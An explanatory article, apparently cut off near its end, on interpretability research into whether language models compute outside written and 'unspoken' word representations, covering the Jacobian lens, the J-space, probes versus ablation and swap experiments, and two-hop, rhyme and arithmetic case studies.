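# Do Language Models Carry Out Routine Computation Outside Their Verbal Reasoning?

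## What is a language model's verbal channel, and what would it mean to compute outside it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and they train chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude further to follow instructions and answer questions. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. It can also answer immediately, even when the question requires an intermediate step. Research from 2026 indicates that part of this unwritten work runs through internal states that stand for particular words, which the model could produce but does not write. Most of the computation inside a model seems to involve neither written words nor these internal states. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, do not yet know whether routine or well-practised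 computation belongs to this remainder, or whether practice put it there.

### One prompt, one forward pass

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, keeps 2,304 numbers per position. The vector initially encodes little more than which token is there. A stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B) then processes it, and each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its values on a particular text activations.

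In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "is", the last word of the prompt, can carry information about legs and webs. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top-scoring token, "8", becomes the output. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce the next token, the model adds "8" to the text and runs again.

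The spider question takes two steps that must happen in order, because the model has to identify the animal before it can retrieve the number of legs. A problem's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits the serial depth it can handle. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around this limit. If the model first writes "The animal is a spider", the word "spider" becomes part of the text, and later passes can start from it and use all their layers for the next step.

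### Written words and unspoken words

Written reasoning is verbal in the ordinary sense that people can read it, and so can the model on its next pass. Activations can be verbal in another sense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) reports that certain directions in the residual stream each correspond to one token in the vocabulary. Strengthening the activation along one of these directions makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token now or later. A method called the Jacobian lens finds these directions, and the J-space is the set of activations that a small number of them can combine to form.

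An active direction of this sort is an unspoken word, which the model may or may not go on to write. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), warns against confusing the J-space with a chain of thought, because the J-space operates in the model's activations, not in its written text. The verbal channel consists of written reasoning and unspoken words, and a computation can use one without the other.

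Sometimes a word appears both in the model's written text and among its unspoken words. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high among the unspoken words just before the model wrote "Soccer". In the spider prompt, the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it active in the middle layers. Other information appears in neither the written text nor the unspoken words. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line already holds so that it breaks the line in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, number words were essentially absent from its unspoken words.

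An unspoken word can be active without affecting how the model does the task. When the model continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is among its unspoken words, but overwriting it with "French" does not stop the model from continuing in Spanish. Computing outside the verbal channel can therefore mean either that the channel lacks the relevant information or that the computation does not depend on the information there.

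The spider example also shows that we can't conclude that a model worked without words just because it wrote nothing down. Even if we established that it worked without words, we would still need to compare less and more training to show that practice was the cause.

### Routine, practised, flexible and automatic

Routine computation is processing that a task requires constantly and in the same form, such as continuing a text in the same language. Practised computation is computation that the model performed many times during training. Flexible computation uses a piece of information in whatever way the current question requires. For example, given "France", the model might need the capital, the main language or the continent.

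These properties often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. Single-digit addition is heavily practised, but it is not routine because most texts don't require it. If a prompt requires every sentence to end in an invented symbol, adding the symbol becomes routine even though the model has hardly practised it. A computation can also be both heavily practised and flexible. A model has seen France's capital, language and continent many times in training, but which of them it needs still depends on the question.

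Anthropic's summary describes continuing a passage as a skill that Claude has practised on enormous amounts of text and that runs automatically. That description is fair, but the example doesn't show why the unspoken word "Spanish" plays no role there. The reason could be that continuing a passage is among the things a language model has practised most, that it is routine, or that it requires no unusual use of the information.

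The expectation that practised operations might bypass unspoken words comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which goes back to Bernard Baars's work in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that run in parallel and largely in isolation. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explain that on this theory information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors so that any of them can report it or act on it. In the same collection, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors list four conditions for such a system: specialised modules, a workspace of limited capacity, broadcast to every module, and selection of new contents that depends on the current ones. An operation with its own dedicated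 circuit does not need the broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues applied this idea to language models and predicted that information must be in the J-space when a task requires reporting it or computing flexibly with it, but not when a task uses it in routine processing. The theory is the source of this prediction but not evidence for it, because a language model has no recurrent loops within a forward pass and Gurnee and colleagues' paper does not show clearly separate modules.

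Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to the brain. In his part of the commentary, he argues that if many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a consistent direction for it is efficient, much as programmers give shared data a standard format. If only one circuit reads the concept, and only when one other circuit has produced it, the pair may not use the shared direction. On this argument, whether a concept is stored in the shared format depends on how many circuits need it. Practice would matter only insofar as it builds such private connections, so a very well-practised result that many circuits use could stay in the shared format indefinitely.

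Gurnee and colleagues use "automatic" for tasks they find to be independent of the J-space, such as continuing a text, detecting an anomaly and recalling a single fact. They suggest that this independence could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model, so that a task would count as automatic if it tested as independent. They add that this only partly matches human automaticity.

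Researchers can define "automatic" tasks as those a model can still do without the J-space, but they can't then present it as a finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. That claim would be true by definition, whatever the experiments showed. To make it testable, they have to decide beforehand which tasks count as automatic on other grounds, such as how often the tasks came up in training or whether the model always uses the information for the same purpose.

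The paper partly does this by proposing that the J-space comes into play when an intermediate result has to reach a downstream circuit that the context selects. Line-breaking and naming a line's length differ on that criterion before any experiment, so comparing them is not circular. But Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks for which the distinction was clear, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will engage the J-space. The general claim that automatic processing bypasses it is therefore less well supported than the particular results. The definitions of "routine" and "practised" above don't mention the J-space, so a claim that either kind of computation bypasses it could turn out to be false.

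### Information that is readable and information that is used

If a computation does not run on unspoken words, it must run on something else in the activations, and researchers usually look for a subspace. The residual stream at one position can be treated as a point *h* in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction is a vector *u* of length one, and the dot product *u*·*h* measures how far *h* lies along it. A subspace of dimension *k* contains every sum of multiples of *k* independent directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. If the rows of a matrix *U* are *k* perpendicular directions in the subspace, then *UᵀUh* is the part of *h* inside it. Ablating the subspace deletes that part by replacing *h* with *h* − *UᵀUh*.

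Researchers usually look for information in a model's activations with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from those activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as testing what information is present in a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

A probe can recover information from a model's activations even when the model cannot reason about it. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a probe for the day of the year to the activations of Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, at the very start of its training. The probe accounted for 95.6% of the variance. An untrained network cannot reason about the calendar, but its activations retain enough about the date in the input for the probe to recover it.

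To test whether a model uses information that its activations contain, researchers can change an activation, let the forward pass continue, and see whether the answer changes. Fadnavis and colleagues did this with questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd, 42% of which Gemma 2 2B answered correctly. At layer 1, near the start of the network, a probe for the day of the year accounted for 98% of the variance. Ablating the subspace that the probe read from lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, no more than ablating a random subspace would. The researchers then searched the same layer for a subspace that the model needed to answer correctly. They found a four-dimensional one, and ablating it lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. Ablating random four-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by an average of 0.04 points.

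The angle between the readable subspace and the destructive one was about 88 degrees, as expected for two subspaces picked at random in a space that large. Three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, lost nearly all their accuracy in the same way. The accuracy of the least affected, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 51% to 6%.

The negative half of this result is more secure. Removing the direction from which a probe could read the date did not harm the model's performance, either because the model never used that direction or because the same information was available elsewhere. The positive half, that the model computes durations in the four-dimensional subspace, needs more caution. Fadnavis and colleagues describe their search as maximising the damage from ablation, so a large drop is to be expected, and random subspaces are a weak comparison. Removing the four directions along which the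 activations varied most, with no search for damage, already caused a drop of 18.5 points.

The way the model failed is also suspicious. A model that had only lost track of the dates should still guess a duration, but after the ablation this one stopped answering the question. None of its outputs began with a readable number, and the loss on the correct answer, a measure of how improbable the model makes it, rose by 69 units. Guessing evenly among 365 possible durations would give a loss of about 6.

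The control tests count against the simplest version of that worry. With the same four directions removed, Gemma 2 2B still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly, so the ablation had not destroyed its general ability to produce numbers. Its score did fall by 10 points on questions about what remains after removing some items, which Fadnavis and colleagues attribute to a shared representation of numerical difference. The subspace probably matters specifically for questions of this form. The ablation doesn't show whether the subspace holds the duration, the dates or something about how the question is phrased.

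A direction that a probe can read may or may not affect the model's behaviour, so each case has to be tested. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction from the residual stream flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements, against 0.7% for randomly chosen features. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes and does not work in language, probe directions mattered about as little as random ones.

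Interventions that change a model's answer in a predicted way give better evidence than those that only break the model. Fadnavis and colleagues call their search Distributed Alignment Search, a name that originally referred to a technique of this kind. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the technique as finding a subspace whose contents researchers can swap between two runs, like the value of a variable in a program. If the subspace holds a date, swapping in another date should produce the answer for that date. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cautions that a subspace that passes this test may still be a flexible fit to the data rather than the model's own mechanism, and that it should also predict results the search did not optimise for.

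The spider prompt does well by this standard. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" among the unspoken words, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Six is the correct number of legs for an ant, whereas general damage could have produced any wrong answer. They also derived the directions for the two words from averages over a thousand unrelated texts, rather than fitting them to questions about legs.

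## How do researchers find words that are active inside a model but not written?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, supplied the directions for "spider" and "ant". It is used to find which words a model would become more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text, if an activation in the middle of the model were slightly different.

### From a small change to a ranking of words

Suppose *h* is a model's activation at one layer and one position in a text. If a researcher adds a tiny amount to one of the numbers in *h* and runs the remaining layers, the final-layer vector at that position shifts slightly. The final-layer vectors at later positions shift too, because attention carries the change forward. If the change is very small, doubling it doubles the shift. This proportional response is the first-order effect.

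A Jacobian matrix lists how fast each output number changes as each input number changes. For example, if raising the fifth number of *h* by 0.01 raises the ninth number of the final vector by 0.03, the entry in row nine and column five is 3. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives these rates directly, so researchers don't have to change the input numbers one at a time.

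The rates differ from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resembled the model's training data. Within each text they covered every pair of a source position *t* and a target position *t′* at or after it, which makes 8,256 pairs. The result is one square matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*) ]

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the activation at layer ℓ, *z*(*t′*) is the final-layer vector, and E stands for the average over texts and pairs of positions. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they took *z* from the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

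To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*ₗ, which stands in for all the remaining layers. They then apply the model's own last steps, which are a rescaling called normalisation, the unembedding matrix *W* that gives every token a score, and the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J*ₗ*h*ₗ ) )

Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, and the tokens at the top are the unspoken words. Each row of the matrix *WJ*ₗ is one token's J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a token's score is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction for that token, divided by a number that is the same for all tokens. The ranking therefore depends only on the dot products.

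Averaging makes these directions general. On the spider question, strengthening the model's internal representation of "spider" makes "8" more likely, because later layers look up the number of legs. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix this effect with the effect on the word "spider" itself. In most other texts, strengthening "spider" still makes the word "spider" more likely to come up but has no particular effect on "8". Averaging across a thousand unrelated texts should therefore weaken the link to "8" while preserving the link to "spider".

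*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) works out which directions the average emphasises. A change along them grows from layer to layer, acts similarly in different contexts, and has a steady effect across successive positions, as a document's topic does. Information that changes from one token to the next, such as word type, tends to cancel in the average, however much the model relies on it. Part of what the lens leaves out is therefore missing because of how the lens is constructed.

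The average also depends heavily on a minority of position pairs. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this in the open model Qwen3-8B in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. The strongest effects ran from a position to itself or a near neighbour, or passed through a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many others. The researchers built a lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate ranked in the top ten. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It fell to 16.5 when they kept only the strongest 1%, so some of the weaker pairs are useful.

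Fitting a lens takes fairly little text. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, describes fitting one to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts, and Gurnee and colleagues found in tests that ten texts work almost as well as a thousand. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

### The J-space

The lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, even one that has little to do with words. Researchers therefore need a rule for which words count as present in an activation before they can measure how much of it consists of unspoken words.

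A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and combinations of the J-lens vectors can usually reach every point in the space. If every combination counted, every activation would consist entirely of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a small number *k* of vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only nonnegative weights. The J-space is the set of all points

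*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a*ᵢ ≥ 0,

where *v*₁ to *v*ₖ can be any *k* of the J-lens vectors.

A three-dimensional example shows the shape of the J-space. Suppose the only J-lens vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and *k* is 2. Each pair of vectors produces a quarter of a plane, which is a simple cone, meaning that multiplying any of its points by a positive number gives another point in it. The J-space is all three quarter-planes together, like two walls and a floor meeting in the corner of a room.

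Despite its name, the J-space in this example is a union of cones, not a linear subspace. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each one. This J-space contains (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1, 1), which needs three vectors. It also contains (1, 0, 0) but not (−1, 0, 0).

Most activations lie outside this set. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the set, and the non-J-space component is what remains after subtracting that point. In the example, (3, 1, 2) has the J-space component (3, 0, 2) and the non-J-space component (0, 1, 0).

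A real vocabulary has too many possible sets of 25 vectors to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up an approximate solution step by step. Many J-lens vectors point in similar directions, and the algorithm sometimes picks a vector similar to the right one instead. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated 21 as an intermediate result, the algorithm selected tokens including "twent", "26" and "29".

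### How much it holds, and in which layers

To count the active words at a position, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the approximation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, which means that most of the variation lies outside the active words. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cautions that this figure is not a share of the model's dimensions and does not translate directly into an amount of information.

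Another estimate of the J-space's share uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into a large set of recurring features. Gurnee and colleagues set aside features that merely promote the next token. Among the rest, the features that lined up closely with a few J-lens vectors made up at most about 15% of the full set.

The J-space can apparently hold many words on one theme but only a few unrelated items, so 25 active vectors do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were already active. A few items later, nearly all of the list's 80 animal words ranked in the top 25 at some layer, including those it had not yet read. In a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any one position, and only one or two in any single layer. When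 a list switched from animals to colours, the colour words quickly displaced the animals.

Researchers can read unwritten words only in some of a model's layers. In Sonnet 4.5, these layers run from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and the same word often stays near the top of the ranking over many token positions. The top-ranked tokens are mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly the token the model is about to produce in later ones.

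These measurements all depend on the lens, so the early boundary could reflect a weakness of the method. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use the lens. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, and gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other. In early layers, the activation also shifted gradually. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then jumped to the activation for the other.

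Something does seem to change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain words. Yan and colleagues found that the errors in the lens's linear approximation grow with distance from the final layer, which would make early layers hard to read even if they contained words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a variant called R-Lens, which calculates influence differently and detected some intermediates in earlier layers than the J-lens did. The boundaries also vary between models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found that the blocks of layers were less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

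### Swapping and removing words

Researchers also use the J-lens vectors to change activations. In a swap, they exchange the strengths of two words. J-lens vectors for related words overlap, so measuring each strength with a separate dot product would count the shared part twice. Gurnee and colleagues instead find the weighted sum of the two vectors that is closest to the activation, and use the two weights as the strengths.

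Suppose the activation *h* is (3, 1, 2), the source vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the target vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Only the target vector contributes to the second number of *h*, which is 1, so the target's coordinate is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The target therefore contributes 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to the first number, which is 3. The source contributes the remaining 2.25, so its coordinate is 2.25.

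After the exchange, the source has 1.25 and the target has 2.25:

1.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 0)

Both vectors have zero as their third number, so the third number of *h* stays at 2 and the new activation is (2.6, 1.8, 2). In general, the swap replaces *h* with *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), where the columns of *V* are the two vectors, *c* holds the coordinates of *h* along those vectors, and σ exchanges the two coordinates. In a real model, the swap leaves *h* unchanged in the thousands of dimensions perpendicular to both vectors.

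Gurnee and colleagues usually make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, so that a layer inside the band cannot restore the original word. Neuronpedia found it easy to overshoot this way in smaller models and got better results with fewer layers. If neither word is active, both coordinates are close to zero and swapping them changes almost nothing, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model does not use words.

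Ablation removes a word without putting another in its place. For a single direction *d*, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines ablation as replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*. Removing "spider" from the example turns (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2). Removing "ant" instead gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), so the first number also falls by more than half. Ablating one word therefore partly removes others whose vectors point in similar directions.

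To suppress unspoken words in general, Gurnee and colleagues find the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and remove the activation's projection onto each. They repeat this across a range of layers that differs between the light, medium and heavy versions. They skip any token that is among the model's ten most likely outputs without the intervention, because removing those could stop the model from giving an answer it had already worked out. For comparison, they remove random directions.

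Ablating the top ten vectors is a severe intervention, but about 25 are typically active, so many remain. Nanda also expects an ablation to remove only part of each concept, because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. If the model can still do a task afterward, the safe conclusion is that the task didn't need the strongest words in the form the lens finds them.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

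Researchers were already translating middle layers into words before the J-lens. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the model's last steps directly to an intermediate activation. It is the J-lens with *J*ₗ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the final layer, which is reasonable in late layers, where little processing remains, but less accurate in earlier layers.

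*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) learns, for each layer, a linear map and a constant that make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable in early layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

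A lens trained to predict the model's output can rank the final answer above the intermediate words researchers are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars in order to answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the output, gave "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" ranked lower.

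Nanda attributes this to the difference between correlation and causation. A regression predicts what the final layer will contain when "basketball" is active in a middle layer, so it includes whatever later layers usually compute. The Jacobian measures what happens if "basketball" alone becomes very slightly stronger.

The two methods are mathematically closer than this suggests. Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about their own related lens, but they point out that real activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one activation. The second point is probably important, because when "France" is active at one position, other positions often hold related information, and a regression can attribute the effects of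 that information to the one activation under study.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step facts, associations, translation, order of operations, rhyme and misspelled words. The researchers checked how often each lens ranked the intermediate near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost no intermediates for rhymes and associations.

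On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate result changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer to the expected alternative more often than swaps using the other lenses. As with probes, interventions are stronger evidence than readings alone.

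Researchers disagree somewhat about why the J-lens outperforms the logit lens. Nanda attributes most of its measured lead to later tokens, since versions that consider only the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens. Yan and colleagues found that later tokens helped in Qwen3-8B, but that the current position contributed more. Their count of recovered intermediates fell from 18.7 to 17.1 when they used only same-position effects, and to 15.0 when they left those effects out.

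Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens matched the model's next-token predictions less well than either alternative through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the steps leading to it.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The study did not test the claim about intermediates, so this result does not contradict it. The other measure is a bigger problem for the J-lens, which is supposed to capture what a model may say later. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens up to five positions ahead, and in the larger model the gap was wider at the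 later positions than at the first.

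## Which unwritten reasoning depends on the unspoken words?

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which suggests that the model uses this intermediate word to look up the number of legs. But one prompt doesn't show how often this happens, and a swap could also turn 8 into 6 without any step-by-step reasoning.

### Questions that take two steps

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 similar factual prompts, called two-hop prompts. They picked each replacement at random from the intermediate's own category, so an animal replaced an animal, for example. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

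Those rates are high for a criterion that general damage to the model would seldom meet. The failed trials don't show that the model reasoned without unspoken words, because the J-lens vector for a word may poorly match the direction the model uses.

The mismatch is worst for names that take several tokens, because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for whole words by averaging activations at points where the word was about to appear. They asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the whole-word directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not. In a test with 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often on names of several tokens, while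 whole-word swaps still worked well.

The first step can also start from a picture. In a test from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a model saw a Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. Changing the country-related part of the activations changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Both halves of the new answer fit Greece, which suggests that the model used the substituted country to look up both the city and the region. The same kind of intervention failed when the model had to give the capital's airport code.

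Some models do little unwritten two-step reasoning that could be redirected. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to answer two-step questions without written steps only began to appear in its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters.

### Could the swap carry the answer with it?

If the direction for "ant" overlapped with the direction for "6", swapping in "ant" would also add some "6". The answer would then change even if the model never looked up how many legs an ant has.

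Nanda considers a subtler version of this explanation, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might detect a general Frenchness in "champagne" and, in parallel, detect that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two would give "Paris" without a separate step that identifies France. If "France" and "Paris" share a Frenchness component, swapping "France" for another country would change that component and therefore the answer.

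If either explanation is right, the swap works through something the intermediate shares with the answer, so swapping the intermediate should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps at different depths in Sonnet 4.5, and the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In the layers between, changing "spider" affects the answer more than changing "8" does. Nanda considers this good evidence against both explanations, although he found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate in Qwen 3.6 27B.

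*MicroLens* (2026) also found that the timing of an intervention matters. Replacing the activation at the word "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo", but only up to layer 21. From layer 22 onwards the answer stayed "Moscow", because information about the country had already passed to later positions. J-lens swaps also had to come before this transfer, and after the layer at which the lens first detected both words. Swapping "undue" for "rural" in a prompt about opposites changed the answer from "due" to "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. The lens did not rank "comfortable" in its top five until layer 23, so no layer was suitable and the swap never worked. This failure reflects the limits of the lens and is not evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

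These words were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to infer them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to study an inferred intermediate, the entity that connects the two facts, in a model trained on two-hop questions. The lens gave that entity a high probability by layer 5, before the second step began. This evidence comes from reading activations rather than changing them, but it supports the same order of events.

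### Which part of an intermediate matters

The depth control shows that the model uses the intermediate before it has the answer. It doesn't show that the answer depends mainly on the unspoken word, because the model's full representation of an intermediate may contain much more than one J-lens vector.

To measure the contribution of the rest, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they collected prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split the direction into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

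On 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to the expected alternative 61% of the time, about the same as the 60% from swapping J-lens vectors directly. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so 28% of the time.

Even that 28% may depend on unspoken words. If the swapped remainder indicates France, later layers could activate the word "France", which would change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by repeating the swap while holding the J-space part of the intermediate at its values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell to 6%.

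However, holding those values fixed also keeps the original word active, so the model has unspoken words that indicate China and a remainder that indicates France. The 6% shows that the model rarely follows the remainder when the two conflict, but it doesn't show how well the remainder would work if the words were missing. Still, this is the most direct evidence that two-step reasoning depends on unspoken words, because the researchers found the intermediates without the J-lens and traced most of their effect to the J-space.

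### Plans and decisions

A rhyme involves another kind of intermediate, the rhyming word, which the model has to choose before it writes the words that lead up to it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

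The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the change in the rhyme, because a swap that only made the model more likely to say "light" would not explain why the word before it changed. Nanda concludes that the model represents the planned ending and works out which word would naturally precede it. However, neither the rhyme result nor the arithmetic result below replicated in Qwen 3.6 27B.

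In another prompt, the model had made a series of choices between A and B, ending with A. The latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and it had to choose again. Words such as "repeat" were active at the end of the happy version, and words such as "switch" at the end of the sad one. Swapping these words between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both cases. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but the model had to work out which one applied. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no other good reason for the final full stop to carry information about repeating or switching.

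He is more cautious about a test in which the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". The directions for a word and its translation probably overlap, so the swap may have acted on the Chinese answer directly.

### A calculation with two intermediates

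To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model has to find 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. Opus 4.5 gets the right answer without writing out the steps. In roughly the first third of its layers, the J-lens detects none of these numbers. All three then rise together in the lens's ranking until 21 reaches first place at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 42 reaches first place about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 does so in the final layers.

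Gurnee and colleagues checked this order with a method that doesn't use the J-lens. They averaged the activations over many calculations in which the first sum was 21 and over others in which it was a different number, then added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. This changed the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, but not at much earlier or later layers. The corresponding change to 42 worked at around 79%, and the change to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda considers the agreement between the two methods significant. He adds that the paper shows only a sample of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

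The averages show when each number matters but not whether an unspoken word carries it, because they capture everything that differs between the two sets of calculations. J-lens swaps on Sonnet 4.5 test this. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the most likely answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because the model had different operations left to perform on 63. The word "doubled" was also active, and replacing it with "tripled" produced 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

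In the first addition, by contrast, swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had essentially no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model adds these two numbers outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the expected alternative much more likely, but 49 remained the top answer.

Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Adding small numbers is very familiar, but so is doubling, and the swap from "doubled" to "tripled" worked. The researchers also made these swaps only in the upper half of the layers, so they would have missed any use of the words for 4 and 17 in earlier layers.

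Even in this example, the unspoken words are only an outline of the calculation. When Gurnee and colleagues traced which parts of the activations influenced the answer, most of the influence came from parts that the J-lens could not match to words.

### One word, many operations

An unspoken word could affect an answer by supplying an intermediate result that later layers combine with knowledge stored in their weights, or by passing on an answer the model has already computed elsewhere. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) calls the first recombination and the second relay, and points out that an ordinary swap between two runs usually can't distinguish them.

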